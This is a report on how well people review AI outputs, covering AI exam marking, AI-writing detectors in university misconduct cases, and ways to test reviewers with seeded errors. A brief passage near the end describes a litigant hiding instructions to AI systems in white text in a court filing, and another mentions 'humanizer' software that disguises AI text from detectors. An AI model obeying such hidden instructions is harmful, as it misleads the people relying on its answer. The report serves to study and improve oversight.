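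Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", but promising for training markers and checking their work. Its main objections are bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Students in England can challenge a mark and ask for a review, which is difficult if nobody can explain how the mark was decided. On July 16, 2026, Ofqual updated its April 2024 policy on regulating AI (Ofqual, 2024), but the regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. That month, Ofqual's chief regulator described AI as "not actually as good as you might think" at marking, FE Week reported.

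It is harder to decide how much a person must do for the AI not to be the sole marker. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, considers having people mark all or some of the answers again, or only monitor the statistics. She concludes that how much human involvement accountability requires is still an open question. She also warns that agreement with human marks isn't enough to show that AI marks are valid, since an AI could reach similar marks by rewarding the wrong things.

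Some awarding bodies have gone further than the definition. City & Guilds, which offers vocational qualifications, tells assessors to review every submission in full if they use AI. This rules out approving the AI's marks without reading the work, but it doesn't prevent anchoring, because an assessor could read the whole submission with the AI's mark already in mind.

Ofqual favours a use of AI that avoids this problem. The examiner marks first and the AI then flags marks that look inconsistent, so the examiner has no suggested mark to anchor on. The Kenyan clinicians' AI similarly checked the record after they had written it. A second examiner could look at the flagged answers without seeing either mark. This saves no marking time, so it will appeal less to anyone who wants AI mainly to cut costs, but it could catch errors that human markers make today. An AI that squeezes marks towards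 the middle would also flag many excellent and very weak essays unnecessarily, and the extra reading would add to the cost.

### Who would notice a wrong classroom mark

The Lowell teacher could spot the errors because she knew her pupils' work and had not set the scores herself. When a teacher uses AI for classroom marking, that teacher is best placed to notice a mistake but has already approved the mark. There may be no second marker, no random check of marks and no period for reporting errors.

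Students will notice some mistakes. A student who expected 80 and got 67 may ask why, although a fluent explanation from the AI could persuade them that the mark was fair. One who deserved 50 and got 66 has no reason to complain and may not find out that they need help. Complaints would therefore mostly reveal marks that were too low, and mostly those of students confident enough to question a teacher. Each mark may matter little, but a year of them can influence which class a student joins or which exam they enter.

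A teacher can check for squeezed marks with little extra time by marking a few essays before looking at the AI's marks. Suppose 30 essays take ten minutes each to mark by hand, and AI saves 23% of that time, as in Brussels. Marking all 30 with AI saves 69 minutes, while marking six by hand and the rest with AI still saves 55. The six should include some students who usually do very well and some who usually do very badly, because squeezed marks differ most from a teacher's own for those students.

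Six essays are too few to reveal a rare error, such as a zero for a good answer. To find such errors, the teacher could reread any essay whose mark is far from the student's usual mark.

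## Investigating students flagged by AI-writing detectors

Many universities run essays through software that looks for AI-written text, and a teacher, an official or a panel then decides whether the student broke the rules. Human review is meant to catch the detector's false alarms before they become findings of misconduct. Unlike students given the wrong mark, who may never find out, wrongly accused students know about the mistake at once but have difficulty proving it.

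### What a detector measures

Detectors look for statistical patterns in wording. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts them into three kinds. The earliest detectors measure how predictable the words are, because language models tend to choose likely ones. Zero-shot detectors also use a language model's probabilities, but in more elaborate ways, such as comparing those of two models. Classifiers are trained to tell human and AI text apart using large collections of both. None of them has information about how the student worked, so they can flag an honest student who writes in a predictable style.

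Turnitin, the product used in most of the cases below, gives the teacher a percentage and highlights the suspect passages. Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection* defines the percentage as the share of the essay's continuous prose that the software judges to be AI-generated, so a score of 84% doesn't mean an 84% chance that the student cheated. UW-Superior's guide for teachers, *Canvas*, however, says that a higher score means AI use is more likely. This may be roughly true, since Turnitin finds more false alarms at low scores and shows an asterisk in place of scores from 1% to 19%, but it encourages teachers to read the score as a probability of guilt. The University of Melbourne's staff guide, *Turnitin*, warns that the score does not indicate misconduct.

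### From a flag to a finding

Procedures differ, but a case typically goes through these steps:

1. The teacher sees the score and looks for other signs of AI, such as invented references.
2. The teacher reports the case. At the Australian Catholic University (ACU), the lecturer in charge has to attach supporting evidence, according to ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*.
3. An academic integrity officer decides whether to investigate. Adelaide University's *Academic Misconduct Procedure* has the officer examine the report within five working days.
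4. The student responds in writing or at a meeting. Some universities also hold an oral examination, or viva, about the essay.
5. An officer or panel decides, usually by asking whether misconduct is more likely than not. The penalties in ACU's *General Academic Integrity matters* run from compulsory training to the loss of a degree.
6. The student can appeal within the university, and may then be able to go to an outside complaints body or a court.

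### How many flagged students are honest

Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, AI wrote 1,000 of them, and the detector finds 80% of those. The number of honest students it flags depends on its false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | AI-written essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Honest share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 800 | about 2 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 4% | 800 | 360 | 31% |

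Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, one in ten flagged students would be honest, and at 4% nearly one in three would be.

The share of flags that are false depends as much on how many essays AI wrote as on the detector. If AI had written only 100 of 10,000 essays, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate might flag 80 of them and 99 honest ones, so most accusations would be false. If AI had written 5,000, only about 1% of the flags would be false. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* suggests that the second case may now be closer to reality. It also notes that a high score may reflect AI use that the student was allowed and had disclosed. As AI use spreads, more flags will correctly identify AI-written text in essays that involved no misconduct.

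The risk of a false alarm also builds up over a degree. If each essay had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a student who submitted 30 essays would have a 26% chance of at least one. In practice, detectors probably flag the same students repeatedly because their style resembles AI writing.

### Why a panel may add little

A panel that sees only the detector's score has no evidence beyond what got the student flagged. At a 1% false alarm rate, about 90% of the flagged students did submit AI-written work, and at 4% about 69% did. Both figures meet a "more likely than not" standard of proof. The panel could therefore follow its rules correctly, uphold every case and catch none of the false alarms, punishing 90 honest students at the lower rate or 360 at the higher. A high score may also bias how members read other evidence, through the same anchoring that kept teachers close to a suggested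 mark.

A second detector helps less than it seems to. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained 23 detectors, each set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. In total, 11.9% of human-written abstracts were flagged by at least one detector. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%, so they tended to make some of the same mistakes. Agreement between two detectors is some evidence, but a teacher who tries several until one gives a positive result will accuse many more honest students than a teacher who uses only one.

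A teacher's own impression that a flagged essay reads like AI is not strong evidence either. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at a US master's programme to judge 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to the detector GPTZero. The officers did better than chance, but their answers imply that they leaned towards "AI" for about a third of the human essays. Leaning one way on a rating scale is much weaker than making an accusation, but at that rate a teacher would suspect about 3,000 of the 9,000 honest essays in the example.

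Evidence of how the student wrote the essay is more useful. A version history, for example, records how a document grew. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of honest students can show a convincing history and 20% of those who submitted AI text can fake one. If the panel upheld only cases without a convincing history, it would punish 9 honest students instead of 90 at the 1% false alarm rate, and 36 instead of 360 at the 4% rate. It would also clear 160 students who had used AI.

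Each kind of evidence has a weakness. A student can fake an edit history by slowly retyping a chatbot's essay, and an honest student may not have kept drafts. A viva tests whether the student understands the work, but people can understand an essay they didn't write and forget one they did. Invented references are easy to check, as they are in court filings, but careless note-taking can also produce wrong references. A panel therefore needs several kinds of evidence. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales, recommends much the same in its *Casework note* and adds that the university has to prove its case and the student does not have to disprove it.

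### Current tests of detectors

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text that people wrote without AI. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* describes a test by the research group Epoch AI on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT. Epoch AI counted an "AI" verdict as a flag, but not a "mixed" one. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. By the rule of three, zero flags in a sample this size is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 0.6%.

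Nakajima and Mizuno found an even lower rate for Pangram, which flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. But the share of AI-rewritten abstracts it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a recent Meta model. In the example, a detector that missed 79.8% would leave about 800 of the 1,000 AI-written essays unflagged. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a student is honest. On September 30, 2026, Pangram retired the version they tested.

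Text that a person wrote and AI then polished is harder to classify fairly. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished older abstracts and 80% of the polished newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older originals. When the researchers ran AI-rewritten abstracts through a "humanizer", software that disguises AI text, the detectors flagged 4% or fewer. The researchers conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion.

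That conclusion depends on what the university allows. AI rewrote the polished abstracts under instructions that permitted much more than grammar correction, so the detectors were right about the wording. The flags are correct if the university bans such rewriting, but if it permits it, most of Pangram's flags are false accusations, and no improvement to the detector would fix that.

### Students writing in a second language

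Concern that detectors are biased against non-native English writers goes back to a 2023 study, described in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026). In that study, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by such writers. Detectors have changed a lot since then, and the newer evidence is mixed.

Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After a human editor improved the English without using AI, one detector's rate rose from 20% to 27% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. The study did not include the leading commercial products or compare the writers with native speakers, so it is better evidence against using free detectors than of bias against non-native speakers. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied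 the manuscripts.

Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants and Pangram from 0.3%. The researchers found no sign of a higher rate among international applicants, but there were too few false alarms to rule out a modest difference. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Most of that gap probably reflects real use of AI, which the programme prohibited. At a university that allows students to correct their English with AI, the same pattern of use would lead to more accusations against second-language students, even if the detector had no bias against their own writing.

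A detector's result can also depend on material in the file other than the essay itself. When Isley and colleagues removed headers, formatting marks and essay questions, the classification of 865 essays changed from "AI" to "not AI".

None of these tests covered Turnitin's detector. The company's Chechitelli puts its false alarm rate below 1% for documents it scores as at least 20% AI-written, and at about 4% for single sentences. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that Turnitin checked its detector on 800,000 papers from before ChatGPT. The sample is large, but Turnitin ran the test itself in 2023, so a university that relies on it in 2026 lacks independent, current evidence of the detector's accuracy.

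### The Australian Catholic University

Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reports that ACU's internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them about AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. However, emails and documents obtained by Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, indicated that ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

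ACU's written guidance was sound. In *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*, the university told staff to look for other signs of AI, and to refer cases with scores below 20% only if they had very strong independent evidence. But one paramedic student whose essay scored 84% asked for further evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. ACU also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice it says it has ended.

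A nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for jobs, and she believes she lost a graduate position because of it. A panel can do serious harm by taking too long, even if it reaches the right answer. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

The numbers are hard to reconcile. ACU also said that about half of its confirmed breaches involved AI. If the leaked figures were right, only about 600 referrals didn't involve AI, so there could have been at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches. Those and the roughly 1,500 dismissals would account for less than half of the referrals. Either the leaked figures are too high, as the university says, or many cases ended in some other way or remained open. As with insurance appeals, the number of dismissals doesn't show how many accusations were wrong.

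### Rulings by the ombudsman and a New York court

The OIA has published summaries of five complaints about AI and misconduct. It upheld two, partly upheld one, rejected one and settled one. Because it chose which cases to publish, these numbers don't show how often such complaints succeed, but the summaries do show how panels make mistakes.

In the partly upheld case in OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an international student said in a viva that they had used Google to find synonyms. The panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. It had not looked at drafts, though the university's procedure required it to ask for them, and had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, argues that research had already shown this. The newer results for GPTZero and Pangram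 make it less certain, but the panel should still have considered the possibility.

Another university relied solely on a viva held long after the student submitted the work. It shared none of its evidence beforehand and didn't ask how the student had written the assignment. In a third case, an autistic student supplied planning notes that the panel did not properly weigh. The detector had previously flagged another of the student's essays, which the university accepted as the student's own work. After the OIA upheld the complaint, the university reconsidered and found no misconduct. Independent evidence can also confirm a suspicion. The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted in a viva to using AI.

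In January 2026, a New York court annulled a finding against Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University whose essay had a Turnitin score of 100%. Marber (2026) ruled in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* that the university's decision had no valid basis. The professor who accused Newby later wrote to him that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. The official who issued the finding also handled the appeal, and had not considered results from two other detectors that pointed to a human author.

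The judge did not decide whether Newby had used AI, or whether Turnitin's detector is reliable. Newby's detector results were no better as evidence than the university's, but a panel that accepts one detector's score has little reason to ignore another's. Students who go to court may also have to be named. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) concerns a student who is not allowed to bring such a case anonymously.

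### Whether to keep the detector

The argument for keeping detectors is that teachers will suspect students anyway, and less accurately than a good detector would. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied used no detector and had no system for penalising AI use. Yet its officers rated essays lower when they believed AI had written them, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had in fact written them. An honest applicant whose style seemed artificial could therefore lose out without ever being accused. A detector can at least start a process in which the student gets to reply.

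*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes that an institution first set the highest false alarm rate it will accept and then look for a detector that meets it. Of the tools tested, only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy. That limit would still allow 45 false accusations in the example, so it is reasonable only if a flag leads to a conversation with the student and a review of their drafts. Karr and colleagues likewise accept detectors only as one input alongside drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation.

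The argument for switching off AI-writing detectors is that staff under pressure treat the score as proof, whatever the guidance says. Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's detector in 2023, and Curtin University announced that it would do so from January 2026, according to CAQA's *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*. The University of Melbourne says it doesn't treat the score as definitive proof. A student there told UMSU, the student union, that staff at a hearing had conceded the technology was unreliable, and that the university dropped the allegation a week later. Universities should not hold hearings when the staff running them don't trust the main evidence.

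Some universities have recently dropped Turnitin or its AI detector for other reasons. Southampton objected to the use of students' work to train AI, which Turnitin denies doing (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI*). Newcastle and Westminster have since also decided not to renew their contracts (Luckhurst, 2026, *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*). Arcadia University says it suspended the detector because of new contract terms (*Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, 2026).

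If privacy rules allow, a university that keeps a detector can measure the false alarm rate on its own students by running the detector on essays written before ChatGPT, as Isley and colleagues did. If it flagged none of 3,000 such essays, the rate would probably be below 0.1% for similar students. The test would not cover essays that students now polish with AI, so the university also has to decide how much polishing it allows and tell students before they write.

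## How to test reviewers and repair review that fails

To test reviewers, an organisation needs cases with known answers, which it has to create or find. A university can test an AI-writing detector in the same way, using essays from before ChatGPT because it knows that people wrote them. Many organisations need such cases because they depend on people to judge AI output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, of which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

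### Logs of time and changes

Review software usually records when someone opened a case, when they approved it and what they changed. These logs cost almost nothing to collect, and they can show that a proper review was impossible, as at Cigna, where reviewers spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. If a clinic's doctors typically sign similar notes after ten seconds, they are probably not checking them. A longer time is weaker evidence of how carefully a doctor checked, since they may have left the note open while answering the phone.

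Counts of changes are more misleading. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians correct names and doses, but also turn paragraphs into bullet points and move text between headings. A clinician who rearranges a note but leaves a wrong dose would look diligent by this measure. Setting a target for changes makes this worse. Draft One, made by the US company Axon, turns audio from police body cameras into draft reports. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a police department can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words before submitting a report. Moving words counts, so an officer can meet the target without correcting anything. An officer who receives an accurate draft still has to change it.

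A more useful test is to keep both the first draft and the signed version and have someone count the errors in each. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* did this in 2018 for notes that doctors had dictated. After professional transcriptionists corrected the software's text, 195 errors remained in 75 discharge summaries and 128 in 83 office notes. After doctors reviewed and signed them, 163 errors remained in the summaries and 53 in the office notes. The doctors' review therefore reduced errors by 16% in the summaries and 59% in the office notes, net of any errors they added. Counting takes an expert's time, and the totals give a misplaced word the same weight as a wrong drug.

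This comparison is impossible if the first draft no longer exists. EFF found in 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep first drafts, and quoted an Axon manager who said the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for customers. Axon's 2026 guide describes a newer option, off by default, to keep the original draft.

### Seeded errors

Airports have the most experience with seeded errors. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this with 1–4% of bags. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one. If the screener lets the bag through, the system records a miss.

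*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who found more of the projected threats also did better in the covert tests, so the method can distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones. But it overstates how many real items they would catch. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the projected threats, some of which look artificial.

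The method also needs a lot of data on each person. In the first half-year, it took 93 projected threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last half-year it took 189, because most screeners were scoring so well that their results were hard to tell apart. They may have improved or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 images on average. Ten planted errors would therefore be too few to justify a hospital sending a doctor for retraining.

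Seeds also need upkeep. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, and Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy ones when the average hit rate approaches 90%. In Britain, QinetiQ says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported the national scheme for over 20 years, creating threat items and reviewing the images for quality.

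Suppose a clinic plants 100 errors in AI-drafted notes over a month, and its doctors correct 60. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 50% to 69%. If the AI also made 200 errors of its own that month, about 62 to 100 of them would have got through. At the same catch rate, the interval would widen to 42% to 75% with 30 planted errors and narrow to 55% to 65% with 400. Reviewing the 100 notes at 4.5 minutes each takes seven and a half hours, plus the time to write the errors.

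### Why obvious seeds overstate the catch rate

The confidence interval allows for luck, but it assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. In the clinic's test, suppose half the planted errors were obvious and half were subtle, while only a fifth of the AI's own errors are obvious:

| Kind of error | Catch rate | Planted | Caught | Real errors (per 100) | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
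| Obvious | 90% | 50 | 45 | 20 | 18 |
| Subtle | 30% | 50 | 15 | 80 | 24 |
| Total | | 100 | 60 | 100 | 42 |

The true catch rate is 42%, well below the interval. Planting more errors in the same proportions would narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

Draft One's option for seeding errors uses only obvious ones. A police department can have the software add nonsense to a draft, and one of Axon's examples is a sentence about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. An officer can spot that without remembering the incident or playing the recording. Deleting the sentence shows that the officer looked at the page, but they may still have missed a wrong name or a threat that nobody made.

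The option doesn't produce a catch rate either, because officers can't submit or copy a report until they have removed every planted error. The block is sensible, since a missed error could otherwise end up in court. But a department would learn more if the software also recorded whether the officer had removed the errors before first trying to submit. The audit entries in Axon's guide cover drafts requested, statements signed and settings changed, but not failed attempts to submit.

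Many departments don't want even this simple check. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes Axon's chief executive admitting that most agencies said they wouldn't use it. Kelley's *AI Witness* (2025) reports that in Colorado, police in Arvada and Westminster disabled it, while those in Frederick and Wheat Ridge kept it on. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) discusses a Mother Jones investigation that found agencies had also turned off tools that show which reports AI helped to write. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse AI-drafted police narratives. Kelley quotes their complaint that Draft One doesn't track how many errors officers fix, and that some errors "are so small that they will be missed in review".

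Realistic seeded errors are harder to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten scientific papers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models found them straight away. To make better ones, the researchers had to delete text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. A clinic should likewise remove an allergy from some drafts and add false statements to others. It can use its audits of real notes to decide how many of each kind to plant.

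Seeding doesn't measure false overrides unless the tester also includes outputs confirmed as correct and counts how many the reviewers wrongly change. It also affects the behavior it measures, because people look harder when errors are more common. If the AI is wrong in 0.2% of cases and the tester plants errors in another 3%, reviewers meet 16 times as many errors as before. They may become less careful when the test ends, which is a good reason to keep seeding permanently at a low rate. Someone also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before those errors harm anyone.

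### A second reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer

A second reviewer can find real errors, rather than planted ones, by working from the original material, such as the scan or the recording, without seeing what the AI or the first reviewer decided. Comparing the three answers shows which AI errors the first reviewer corrected, which they missed, and which correct outputs they made wrong.

This takes a lot of time when errors are rare. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the second reviewer must review about 5,000 cases to encounter 100 errors. At ten minutes each, that takes more than 800 hours. A sample of 500 would contain only about ten AI errors, and if the first reviewer had corrected six of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

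The second reviewer also makes mistakes. If they are wrong in 5% of cases, they will get about 25 of the 500 wrong, more than the AI did. A third person should therefore settle disagreements without knowing who gave which answer. This still won't reveal an error that everyone makes, such as a cancer that neither the AI nor either radiologist can see.

Independent work can also show whether an apparent AI error matters. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 AI drafts and found six omissions. They then checked 36 notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases, and in 21 of them the physician had left out the same item. The researchers took this to mean that the items were not critical for safety, but people and AI could also both tend to leave out something important. The drafts contained one invention,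 a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

### Discard samples and later harm

Seeded errors and second reviews of the normal queue both miss cases that never reach a person, so an organisation also needs samples of discarded cases, like those described for litigation and banking. Reviewing some unflagged cases can also make the process less dependent on the AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main US food aid programme. When people reviewed only flagged cases, lowering the AI's detection rate for errors it could recognise from 100% to 60% reduced the number of jurisdictions that met the payment error target from 21 to 17. When ordinary reviews of unflagged cases also continued, the number fell only from 27 to 25.

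The last method starts from a known harm and works back to the decision someone signed. It measures the failures that matter most and suggests realistic errors to plant in the next test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) sets out records that companies could keep on AI-generated research and engineering work, and a hospital or bank could adapt them. For each output, the organisation records whether a person reviewed it, how far AI assisted that review, and what defects were found later. It then reports the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find, by severity.

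Tracing takes little effort if the records exist, but it finds only harm that somebody notices and reports. Recent work also looks safer than it is, because harmful errors can take months to come to light. If a quarter of them surface within six months, a team that has found five by then should expect about 20 in total. Tracing can't give a catch rate by itself, because it misses the errors that reviewers corrected before they did harm.

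### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

When a test shows that reviewers miss too much, one repair is to have them record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University, tested this with 153 primary care doctors and 623 members of the public. Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin conditions. Some answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. Others saw the suggestion from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden.

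The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. Among doctors who received explanations written by a language model, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Among the public it was about 8 points higher on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. For the doctors, the estimated difference in accuracy was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 points in the same direction to 5 in the other.

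Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, written after Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, suggests that the timing can determine whether a doctor catches an error or follows it. The preprint's figures support this less strongly than it implies. The doctors were split among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. The measure of deference is also crude, because the AI was wrong on only two or three of each doctor's images and doctors working alone put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. At that rate, about three in four would have got all of those images wrong even if they had ignored the AI.

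Recording a judgment first doesn't remove the AI's influence either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate. That helps when the AI is right, but it can also make a good first answer much worse.

Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer is still reasonable where this takes little time, as with an image or a short exam answer. It makes less sense for a long clinical note, because the doctor would have to write one first. An organisation could instead ask the doctor for a first judgment on only the most important facts, such as the drug and dose. The recorded judgments also show how often reviewers abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

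### Warnings fitted to the case

A general warning that AI makes mistakes gives the reviewer no idea where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial that researchers in Lahore posted in June 2026, tested a more specific warning. Seventy-two physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. As a general cue, physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers had calculated by averaging the judgments of three other language models.

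The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some of the better evidence for any repair, because the trial was randomised and the markers didn't know which group each physician was in. But the true effect could be small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The scores cover all six cases, so they don't show how often physicians caught the errors in the three cases that had them. The trial also enrolled more than the 50 participants planned in its registry entry. That is harmless if the researchers decided to add participants without looking at the results, but otherwise it would make the finding look more certain than it is.

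What matters most in practice is how often the traffic light would be right. The researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one they tend to make themselves. If the models share a mistake, a green light could make the reviewer less careful. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* offers some reason for optimism, because it found that different models caught surprisingly different errors. Before relying on such warnings, a hospital should measure how many real errors get a green light.

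### Making it cheaper to check

Another repair is to put the evidence next to the claim, so that reviewers can check a dose with one click instead of searching a long recording. Kelley watched an officer in Arvada use Draft One for a mock car theft. The caller spelled out her surname as Martines, but the software wrote "Martinez", and it turned a vape pen into a "bank pen". The officer caught both mistakes. A link from each detail to that moment in the recording would let any reviewer do so quickly.

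Faster checking doesn't necessarily catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies of people checking AI agents' work. People missed small but important errors when shown a long record of everything the agent had done. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that weren't designed to expose them.

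The link also has to lead to the real source. Draft One shows the transcript beside the report, but AI produced the transcript too. Under Axon's default settings, people in a newly created role can read the transcript and generate drafts from it without having permission to play the recording. They could confirm that the report matches the transcript without learning that the transcript is wrong. A document can also contain text that only the software reads. Hopkins describes *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, in which a litigant hid instructions to AI systems in tiny white type on a white page. The trick failed because the court wasn't using AI to decide the filing, but a reviewer elsewhere might never see the instructions behind an AI's answer.

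### Sending uncertain cases to people

If reviewers can't check everything well, the organisation can accept the AI's most reliable decisions without review and have people check the rest. The break-even error rate worked out earlier, 0.83% in that example, can serve as the threshold for review in any group of cases with similar risk. The threshold should be higher where reviewers' time is scarce, and lower where a missed error does much more harm than a wrong correction.

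The number of cases people then have to review depends on how well the AI's confidence picks out its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases, that is a difference of 960 reviews, which a buyer who compared only overall accuracy would have missed.

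Before adopting this arrangement, an organisation should sort a sample of past cases by the AI's confidence and measure the error rate in each group. After adopting it, the organisation still needs a discard sample of the confident decisions. Reviewers may also judge the uncertain cases better without the AI's answer on screen, as the radiology experiments suggested. Routing leaves reviewers with the harder cases, so the organisation should measure the catch rate and the time per case again.

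### Workload limits and training

A cap on cases per hour prevents the worst kind of nominal review. A doctor who spends 4.5 minutes on each note can check about 13 an hour, so a clinic that expects 40 should explain which parts of the check its doctors are skipping. The evidence that caps improve the catch rate is indirect. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that the AI's suggestions influenced experts more under time pressure. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security, describes a study of airport screeners in which the hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of high workload and then declined faster. This supports short stints as well as caps. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied changed position about every 20 minutes.

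Caps require more staff or slower work, which may cancel the savings from using AI. They also don't ensure attention, because a reviewer can approve a case in ten seconds and spend the rest of the allotted time on something else. An organisation that introduces a cap should therefore use seeded errors to test whether it helped.

Training is easier to arrange, but the earlier trial with 44 trained physicians showed that it was not enough by itself. The 72-physician trial also required participants to have completed at least ten hours of training with language models, and the warnings still improved their scores. Training might work better if reviewers were told quickly about real errors they had missed. Airport screeners learn immediately when they have found a projected threat, and EU rules prescribe extra training for those who score below a threshold. The screeners' hit rate rose over the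 four years that Buser and colleagues studied, though familiarity with the images may explain part of the rise.

### Records an auditor should ask for

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends replacing the bare claim of human review with tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. An auditor could begin with these records:

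1. The AI's original output, the version the reviewer approved and the version that took effect, with the model and date for each.
2. The time spent on each case and the number of cases per hour, for each reviewer and for the busiest days as well as the average.
3. The results of seeded tests, including the errors themselves, how the testers chose them and how many reviewers caught before any prompt from the software.
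4. Blind second reviews and discard samples, with the sampling method, every disagreement and how someone settled it.
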